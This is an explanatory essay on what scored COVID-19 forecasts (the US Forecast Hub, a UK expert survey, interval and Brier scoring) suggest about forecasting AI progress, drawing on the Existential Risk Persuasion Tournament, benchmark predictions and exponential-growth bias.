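# What COVID-19 forecast comparisons imply for forecasting fast-moving AI developments

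## How a finding about epidemic forecasts could apply to AI

Forecasting means saying in advance what will happen, usually with a probability or a range, so that anyone can check later. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists, statisticians, companies and volunteers made weekly forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Most of these forecasts came due within a month, and researchers scored them against the official counts. People now also forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when they will match human professionals, and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Governments and companies act on these forecasts, although few of them have come due. Some lessons from the pandemic forecasts may also hold for AI.

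The record of COVID-19 forecasts is an attractive guide to forecasting AI partly because it is large. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a public archive, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 computer models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Every submission was time-stamped, so nobody could improve a forecast afterwards without being noticed. The subject is also relevant because infections can double within days, and some measures of AI have likewise grown at a roughly constant percentage rate. This similarity is one reason commentators have likened the present state of AI to early 2020.

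The 92 million figure counts the output of computer models, and there is much less evidence on human forecasters. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Bosse (2024) found only one study from before his own research that directly compared human forecasts of an infectious disease with those of computer models, and three more since. For one of these, *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) recruited 32 people, and a typical combined forecast used predictions from six of them.

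AI forecasters have few outcomes to check their forecasts against. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. They concluded that it "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration" and that officials nonetheless make decisions based on its methods. Large language models drafted most of the review's text and people checked it, so it is better read as a considered judgement than as new data. The forecasts can also change a lot in a short time. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Without outcomes, nobody can tell which survey was more accurate.

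### The argument by analogy

A finding about COVID-19 forecasts applies to AI forecasts if three conditions hold. The finding must be sound for COVID-19 and not depend on one country, one wave or a handful of participants. Its cause must also affect AI forecasting. And where researchers have already scored AI forecasts, the results should agree with the finding.

Forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths provide good evidence that combining several forecasts is safer than trusting one. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, and only the combined forecast ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its predictions. A common explanation is that models make different mistakes, so combining them removes the dependence on any one approach. Whether this holds for AI depends on how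 much AI forecasters differ from one another. If most of them study the same few charts and read one another's blog posts, they will tend to err in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts will not remove those errors.

The finding still needs to be checked against AI outcomes, and there are few of those so far. The largest relevant exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next group resolves in 2030. Some of the 38 concern AI, while others concern renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons. Combined forecasts beat individual ones in the XPT, which is encouraging, but that result covers all the subjects together.

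The pandemic analogy is most useful when few AI forecasts have come due, because with hundreds of them the AI record alone would be enough to answer the question. But when that record is thin, the argument depends mostly on its premise about causes, which is also the hardest premise to test.

Sarma and colleagues object more generally that human-level AI would be unprecedented and that historical analogies are therefore of limited value. This seems right as a warning against treating software like a virus. It is a weaker objection to comparing forecasters, since the people in both fields are similar, use similar methods and face quantities that can grow quickly. It still applies to some extent, because habits that work when new counts arrive every week may not work when a forecaster has to wait ten years to learn that she was wrong.

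### Terms

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whereas a projection is a claim about what would happen under stated assumptions, for instance that a lockdown stays in place or that spending on AI chips keeps growing at its present rate. If someone forecasts 5,000 deaths and the count is 8,000, the error is 3,000. A projection that misses by as much is harder to judge, because its assumptions may not have held, and usually nobody can observe what would have happened if they had. As Bosse notes, scenario projections may still be more useful for decisions, because they can show what different actions would lead to.

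The line between conditional and unconditional forecasts is blurry in practice. The Forecast Hub asked its teams for unconditional forecasts, but most models relied on explicit or unstated assumptions about how policy and behaviour would change. Much writing about the future of AI also mixes the two. It gives a date that depends on a trend continuing, and readers remember the date as an unconditional forecast.

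The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Forecasts get less accurate as this horizon lengthens. In the US death forecasts that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, errors four weeks ahead were about 76% larger than errors one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The task horizon, a measure of AI ability from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes in 50% of attempts. It is unrelated to how far ahead a forecast looks.

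A forecast question resolves when an agreed source or judge settles the answer. For US deaths, the Hub used counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University, which had faults but arrived every week. Some AI questions resolve on a published test score, and others on an opinion. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. The institute's later survey panel has forecast when more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists.

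A baseline is a simple rule that a forecast should beat. The Hub's baseline used the latest weekly number of deaths as its central forecast for every future week, and nine of the other 27 models did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute used two baselines for the XPT, "no change" and "the trend continues". The choice between them matters for anything that grows quickly, because "no change" is easy to beat and "the trend continues" is hard to beat until the growth stops.

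Domain experts work in the field they forecast, like epidemiologists who forecast deaths or AI researchers who forecast benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI systems). Some studies apply the label more strictly than others. In the German and Polish study, participants classified themselves, and a background in statistics or forecasting was enough to count as an expert. Generalist forecasters make forecasts in many fields without working in them. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers selected for a strong record in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's paper on its survey panel, describes the selection rules. Some superforecasters, for example, qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years on geopolitical questions, but this doesn't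 establish that they are as accurate on epidemics or AI.

A crowd forecast combines the forecasts of several people, usually by taking their mean or median, and an ensemble does the same for several computer models. For Germany and Poland, the crowd and the ensemble predicted the same weekly numbers, so their scores are directly comparable.

### Scoring a forecast

Two scores recur in the evidence. For both of them lower is better and zero is perfect.

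The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will pass an exam by December, one at 20% and the other at 60%, and the system passes. The 20% forecast scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If the system had failed, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.36. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

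The squaring gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A person who believes the chance is 60%, and says so, can expect a score of 0.24. If she says 100% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.40, because she gets the maximum penalty of 1 in the 40% of cases where the event does not happen. Statisticians call scoring rules like this "proper."

Weekly deaths are a number, so the Hub asked for ranges instead. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster gives a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score one. The interval score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it:

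interval score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

Here α is the probability the forecaster gives to the outcome falling outside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. If the outcome is 100 deaths, the range 40 to 80 has a width of 40 and misses by 20, so it scores 40 + 20 × 20 = 440. The range 40 to 120 contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 80. When both ranges contain the outcome, the narrower one scores better. With an outcome of 70, the narrow range would have scored 40 and the wide one 80.

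The Hub's death forecasts came with a median and 11 intervals, from a 10% interval up to a 98% interval. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines them. It multiplies each interval's score by α/2, adds half the distance between the median and the outcome, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half:

WIS = [½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (number of intervals + ½)

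Suppose both forecasters above gave a median of 60 and only the 90% interval. If the outcome is 100, each median is off by 40 and contributes 20. The narrow interval adds 0.05 × 440 = 22 and the wide one adds 0.05 × 80 = 4. Dividing by 1.5 gives a WIS of 28 for the narrow forecast and 16 for the wide one. Because the medians were equally wrong, the whole difference comes from how much uncertainty each forecaster expressed.

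If a forecaster gives only a median, the WIS is the distance between the median and the outcome. The score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, such as deaths, and it splits into three parts: the width of the ranges, the penalty for forecasting too low and the penalty for forecasting too high. It also approximates the sum of the Brier scores a forecast would get on the question "will the number be at most x?" for every possible x. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, describes the WIS as "the de facto standard" for epidemic forecasts.

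Researchers often report the weighted interval score (WIS) relative to a baseline. The Hub's ensemble of death forecasts had a relative WIS of 0.61, which means 39% less error than the "no change" rule after adjusting for how hard each forecast was.

The choice of score can change how forecasters rank, which matters for AI. The weighted interval score (WIS) measures error in absolute terms, so a few weeks with very high counts can dominate an average. Bosse took logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, so the score measured roughly percentage error, and the ranking of forecasters changed. The effect is large for a quantity that keeps doubling. If someone forecasts a task horizon of 2 hours when the answer is 4, and later 8 hours when the answer is 16, the proportional error is the same both times, but the plain WIS would count the later miss as four times as bad.

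The other case concerns outcomes that forecasters thought nearly impossible. If a catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% has a Brier score of about 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% has a score of about 0.998. These scores are nearly the same, although one forecaster thought the event ten times as likely. A logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to what actually happened, separates them clearly. Bracher and colleagues prefer the WIS for deaths because planning hospital beds requires forecasts close to the actual number, but they say the logarithmic score may be more suitable where a single badly misguided forecast could do great harm. Catastrophic risk from AI looks like such a case.

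### What people forecast, and how far ahead

The two fields differ most in forecast horizon. In September 2021 the Hub limited its main ensemble to one week ahead for cases, because longer forecasts had proved unreliable. The shortest AI forecasts usually look months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises a survey from April and May 2026 in which panelists forecast a stricter version of METR's measure, with 80% success instead of 50%, for the end of that year. The median expert also forecast that AGI would arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. An earlier wave covered the valuations and hiring of technology companies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group AI Futures,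 forecasts the date of a narrower milestone, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Field | What people forecast | Usual forecast horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | Reported cases per week | 1 to 4 weeks |
| COVID-19 | Reported deaths per week | 1 to 4 weeks; a few teams up to 20 weeks |
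| AI | Benchmark scores | Up to about 3 years |
| AI | Task horizon | 8 months to about 4 years |
| AI | Revenue and valuations of AI companies | Months to several years |
| AI | Dates of milestones, such as AGI | A few years to several decades |
| AI | Probability of a catastrophe | 8 years (to 2030) and 78 years (to 2100) in the XPT |

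## Domain experts and generalist forecasters

Officials who need to know how an epidemic will develop, or what AI systems will be able to do next year, can ask experts in the field or people who are good at forecasting in general. Many followers of forecasting research expect the generalists to do better. That expectation goes back to a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical events. A claim later spread that the superforecasters among them had beaten professional intelligence analysts by 30%.

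Nobody has shown that superforecasters are 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts. The forum post *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced the claim to a comparison between the analysts' internal prediction market, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the most accurate of several methods for combining volunteers' forecasts. That method pooled a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary volunteers. When the volunteers used a prediction market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts. Part of the 30% difference therefore came from how the researchers combined the forecasts, which is little evidence of who knows more.

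### The UK survey of April 2020

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared 140 UK experts with 2,086 UK lay people. Nearly all answered between 7 and 12 April 2020, during the first national lockdown. They forecast four numbers for the end of that year: deaths in the UK, infections in the UK, and deaths per 1,000 infections both in the UK and worldwide. Each participant gave a best guess and a range with a 75% chance of containing the true answer. If someone judges their uncertainty well, about three of their four ranges should contain the true answer.

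The lay people also took a numeracy test, and Recchia and colleagues reported the top-scoring quarter separately because some of the others had found the instructions hard to follow. The table gives each group's median forecast and, in brackets, the share of its members whose range contained the outcome.

| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of lay people | All lay people |
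| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

The typical member of every group expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred. On this question, the typical expert was off by a factor of 2.5 and the typical numerate lay person by a factor of 3.3, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

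The experts' lead was much clearer on infections and on the fatality rate. Lay people greatly underestimated how many people the virus had infected and greatly overestimated the share it had killed. They had probably seen deaths reported next to confirmed cases, which left out most infections because most infected people were never tested. Epidemiologists know to correct for this.

These two errors partly cancel in a forecast of deaths, because deaths are infections multiplied by the fatality rate. The numerate lay people's medians for the UK, 800,000 infections and 30 deaths per 1,000, multiply to 24,000 deaths, which is close to the 25,000 they forecast directly. They were wrong about infections by a factor of eight and about the fatality rate by a factor of two and a half. Their death forecast still looks nearly as good as the experts', although their picture of the epidemic was much worse.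 Someone forecasting AI developments may likewise get a date roughly right for reasons that will mislead her on the next question.

All three groups were overconfident. The average expert's ranges captured 1.8 of the four outcomes, compared with 0.7 for the average numerate lay person and 0.5 for the average lay person. Recchia and colleagues found that age and gender did not explain the difference between experts and lay people.

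The result is limited evidence about experts. The researchers recruited them through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians and 44 were mathematical modellers (some held more than one role). Nobody earned anything for accuracy, and most participants presumably answered from intuition without running a model. Three of the four outcomes are themselves estimates. The number of infections, for instance, is the official death count divided by a fatality rate that a team at Imperial College London estimated in October 2020. Only deaths were counted directly, and the experts' lead was weakest on that question.

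Expertise helped even less with the pandemic's effects on society. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a tournament that began in 2020, in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly figures for subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias over the following year. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the combined forecast of about 800 members of the public. Teams that had studied the particular subject did better than the others, so specific knowledge helped more than general training in social science.

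### Infectious-disease experts against practised forecasters

Recchia and colleagues compared experts with the public, and warn against concluding that experts would also beat people who practise forecasting. They point to signs that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had outperformed infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts from 404 users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open in the first half of 2021 for *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, but compared them only with computer models, not with experts.

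The closest thing to a matched comparison of specialists and generalist forecasters comes from surveys that Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich ran early in the pandemic. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how they surveyed infectious disease modellers every week from February to May 2020. In their last survey, on 4 and 5 May, they also collected Metaculus forecasts of how many people in the US would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. Recchia and colleagues report both sets of answers. The specialists' median was 256,000 deaths, with an 80% interval from 118,000 to 1.2 million. The Metaculus median was 197,000, with an 80% interval from 120,000 to 460,000. The CDC's eventual count was 379,705.

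The specialists' median was closer, and both intervals contained the outcome, but the Metaculus interval was much narrower. For an 80% interval the weighted interval score (WIS) counts a tenth of the width, so the two forecasts score:

- Specialists: (61,853 + 108,200) / 1.5 ≈ 113,000
- Metaculus: (91,353 + 34,000) / 1.5 ≈ 84,000

The Metaculus score is about a quarter lower, which is better. But with Bosse's logarithms, the specialists win narrowly, with 0.29 to Metaculus's 0.31. With a single question, the winner depends on whether the scoring uses logarithms, a technical choice most readers wouldn't notice.

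*A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* set out to test whether Metaculus had done better than infectious-disease experts in March 2020, when cases were doubling every few days. The experts expected about 20,000 reported US cases by late March, and the count was 122,653, about six times as many. Metaculus showed only its median forecast for the date in question, not the full distribution, which prevented a direct comparison.

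Across all subjects, technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with generalists. In the best one, practised forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was an unpublished extension of *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), in which 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months. In the extension, the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the IARPA tournament and offers superforecasters' forecasts, objected that most of the studies in the review included no superforecasters. He is right, but this also means there is little published support for the claim that superforecasters beat epidemiologists.

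Self-declared expertise also made little difference in the studies of weekly forecasts for Germany, Poland and the UK. Human forecasters predicted cases better than the computer models they competed with, but predicted deaths worse than the combined models. Both results held when the researchers kept only self-declared experts, according to the review in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*.

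None of these comparisons gave equally large groups the same questions and the same information. Together they suggest that specialists clearly beat the public and that practised generalists did about as well as specialists, with a difference too small to rely on.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT offers a better-designed comparison for AI. From June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and about shorter-term indicators in each area. One group had 80 members and the other 89, though published accounts differ on which was which. Participants worked in four stages, alone at first and later in teams. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could change their answers until 31 October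 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Four AI outcomes surprised the participants. Three were results on tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to each outcome, and the last column shows the ratio of the two.

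| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups' forecasts were too low. The superforecasters' were lower every time, but the experts' were also far off. In 2022, the experts expected AI to win an olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

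The ratio of the two groups' probabilities determines how much a reader should learn from a single event. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the experts' 8.6% or the superforecasters' 2.3% was the right probability of an AI system winning olympiad gold by 2025, and then one wins. The win was 3.7 times as likely if the experts were right, so her odds move from 1:1 to 3.7:1, and she should now give the experts about a 79% chance of having had the better number. If she had trusted the superforecasters four to one because of their record elsewhere, the same win would bring her to roughly even odds.

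If no AI system had won gold by 2025, that would have been much weaker evidence for the superforecasters than the actual result was for the experts. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 97.7% chance and the experts 91.4%, a ratio of only 1.07. When a forecaster gives low probabilities to dramatic events, their score improves a little each time nothing happens and worsens a lot when something does, so it takes many uneventful years to tell whether their scepticism reflects good judgement or just caution.

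The four outcomes are not independent, because faster-than-expected progress in language models raised the scores on all of the tests. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, therefore overstates the evidence. Its true weight lies somewhere between a single ratio and the product, probably much nearer the single ratio. The institute also picked out these results as surprises, so the gap on an ordinary AI question is likely to be smaller.

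Domain experts and generalist forecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the third percentile. Neither group beat simple rules such as "no change". The pattern resembles that for COVID-19, where specialists and practised generalists were about equally accurate and the public was well behind.

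The experts did better than the superforecasters on these AI outcomes but worse on others, including some in climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

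### Other AI forecasts with known outcomes

Before the XPT questions resolved, the main evidence came from contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH and other benchmarks. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers and superforecasters both predicted scores that were much too low at first. By the second year the AI researchers had improved, but the superforecasters on the commercial platform Hypermind still underestimated scores the most. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus were the most accurate.

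The Metaculus result complicates any simple ranking of experts and generalists. Anyone can take part there, so most of its users are probably generalists, but they came out near the top while a group of superforecasters came last. The "generalist" category seems to combine two different groups, people who follow AI closely and people who do not. The contests also add less evidence to the XPT than they seem to. They cover the same few years as the XPT and share at least one benchmark with it, so one burst of progress accounts for much of the surprise in each.

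Experts and crowds have consistently underestimated AI progress only since about 2021. In 2016 researchers surveyed 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers some six years later and concluded that, on the broadest tally, they had been about right. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak, inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred.

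Forecasts for 2025 had a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

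The broadest recent attempt to score AI forecasts is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, which covers about 18 months of forecasts. Todd, who writes about careers and AI and forecasts on the institute's expert panel, concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it a little. He thinks a reader who had taken the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

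His examples include his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. The score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most panelists expected METR's stricter task horizon, which requires 80% success, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

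Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI covered expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, yet most of the institute's panel, asked months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The two questions may have had different terms, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. A more likely reason is that the survey respondents trusted recent trends, or AI companies' own announcements, more than the panel did.

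Todd's post is a personal review in which he chose the questions to discuss and did not score every forecast. He also has a view to defend, having argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though his criticism of his own forecasts counts in his favour. Ramez Naam disputes the wider picture in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts of fast progress describe benchmarks and greatly overstate what AI does on real research tasks inside companies. Todd and Naam are largely measuring different things, so if Naam is right, the superforecasters may have underestimated progress on test scores but been more accurate about work.

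### Why AI experts came closer

Knowledge of the field is the natural explanation. An AI researcher in 2022 could know that larger models kept doing better, that several companies were training them, and that MATH scores had jumped that summer. In March 2022, before the XPT began, technicalities and colleagues suggested that expertise might help in a complex field such as machine learning, and gave this a 40% chance.

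Todd also reports evidence against it. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each). Their median answer was about 2054. An OpenAI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. If the proof holds, the median was about 28 years too late on a question about the researchers' own field, which suggests that publishing AI research doesn't make someone a good judge of where AI as a whole is heading.

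Selection could produce the same pattern even if the experts knew no more than other participants. People who think AI will advance quickly are more likely to work on it, and more likely to accept an invitation to a tournament about existential risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI experts in the XPT expected AI to reach benchmarks somewhat sooner than other participants did, and gave higher probabilities to very large economic effects. The climate results fit this explanation well, because people who work on hydrogen or carbon capture presumably also believe in their technology. On this explanation, experts were more optimistic about their own fields, and AI was the field where optimism made forecasts more accurate.

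In the UK survey, the COVID-19 experts gave higher numbers than other people for infections and deaths and much lower numbers for the fatality rate, and they were closer to the truth each time. If they had merely been more alarmed, they would have given higher numbers throughout, so they did know more. The XPT does not allow this test, because its experts leaned towards faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which could reflect either knowledge or enthusiasm.

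The superforecasters' method may matter as much as the experts' knowledge. Generalists usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and adjust from there. This works well when the world changes slowly, and many XPT questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. It also explains why superforecasters were closer on hydrogen and carbon capture. The same method fails when a quantity leaves its historical range, as mathematics scores did. The effects of base rates and selection are hard to tell apart here because under either explanation generalists expect slow change, specialists expect fast change, and which group is more accurate depends on the field.

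In Todd's review, AI company leaders predicted only slightly faster progress than occurred, and they were closer than most independent forecasters. Most people distrust forecasts from AI companies because a chief executive who predicts rapid progress may attract investors and staff. That incentive would be expected to make the forecasts much too fast, but leaders can also see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to spend, which may have offset the bias. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with being one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

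That result does not show that company leaders are generally reliable. Progress was fast over those 18 months, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would look accurate. The same people would look inaccurate in a slow period, but there hasn't been one to test them on since companies began making these predictions in large numbers. The evidence does show that a forecaster's stake in a forecast is a poor reason to dismiss it without checking their earlier predictions.

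### When knowledge of the field helps

In both fields, specialists did best on quantities that outsiders misread. One was the COVID-19 fatality rate, because most people mistook confirmed cases for total infections. Another is benchmark scores, because people who build AI systems know which improvements are under way but not yet in published results. This knowledge is mostly about the present, so it should help less with longer-range forecasts. That would fit AI researchers' poor guess that AI was decades away from solving open mathematics problems, though one milestone is weak evidence.

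Specialists had less of an advantage when the outcome depended on what governments and the public would do. UK deaths in 2020 depended not only on how the virus spread but also on when ministers imposed and lifted restrictions and how people responded, and the experts' median forecast was less than half the true figure. AI's effects on output and jobs similarly depend on managers, customers, regulators and workers as well as on the models. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Since the groups mostly agreed on this, it gives no reason to prefer AI researchers on economic questions.

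The field of expertise also matters, because many important AI questions span two fields and an expert in one may know little about the other. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain levels of skill, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the specialists expected AI to match such a team after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 model already had.

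The specialists were probably the best people to judge how much danger such a model adds, but they were poorly placed to judge when one would arrive. Officials could therefore split the question, asking biologists about the danger and people who follow AI closely about the date, and multiply the answers. Splitting does not guarantee accuracy, because wrong components can combine into a plausible total, as they did for the numerate lay people in the UK survey. But it lets a later reader see which component was wrong. Here it was the date, and anyone who had relied on the 0.3% figure until 2030 would have been using the wrong one of the specialists' two estimates for about five years.

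## Underestimating exponential growth

Most forecasters underestimated COVID-19 in spring 2020, and the XPT participants underestimated AI progress two years later. Both errors seem to be examples of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when extrapolating by intuition. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period, so the amount added keeps getting larger, and most people's intuitive estimates end up much too small.

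If people underestimate AI progress because they misjudge compound growth, anyone who uses an AI forecast should probably raise it. But if the errors have other causes, raising every forecast will make some of them worse.

### A formula for the bias

The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, define the bias as a partial neglect of compounding, which is growth on top of earlier growth. They model a person's perception as if it split an investment between two accounts. One account pays compound interest. The other pays the same simple interest every period and never earns anything on past interest. For a constant growth rate, their formula is:

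perceived growth factor = (1 + a × i)^T + (1 − a) × i × T

Here i is the growth rate per period (0.26 for 26%), T is the number of periods, and a measures how accurately the person sees the growth. The formula reduces to the correct value, (1 + i)^T, when a = 1 and to a straight line, 1 + i × T, when a = 0.

Take something that doubles every four months. The growth rate is 100% per period, so i = 1, and a year contains three periods. The true factor after a year is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A person with a = 0 adds the starting amount three times and gets 1 + 3 = 4. A person with a = 0.5 gets 1.5³ + 0.5 × 3, or about 4.9. The gap widens quickly with the forecast horizon:

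| Time ahead | True factor | Perceived with a = 0.5 | Perceived with a = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 2 years | 64 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 years | 512 | 43 | 10 |

The length of the period matters in this model because nobody makes a mistake over a single period, when there is nothing yet to compound. Even someone with a = 0 gets the right answer after one year if she hears that the quantity grows eightfold every year. If she hears that it grows by about 19% a month, which is the same growth, she predicts that it will grow only 3.3-fold in a year.

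Levy and Tasoff estimated the parameter for a representative sample of Americans, who answered ten questions about the value of financial assets and earned money for accuracy. About a third had a = 0, the median was 0.6, and 96% had a value below 1. Participants answered online and could have used a calculator or asked a friend. Older and better-educated participants did no better, and a chart designed to correct the error had no effect.

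### Reading a growth rate from data

In the best-known experiment, from 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that grew about 2.7-fold each year and asked for its value in 1979, the tenth year. Continuing the series gives about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

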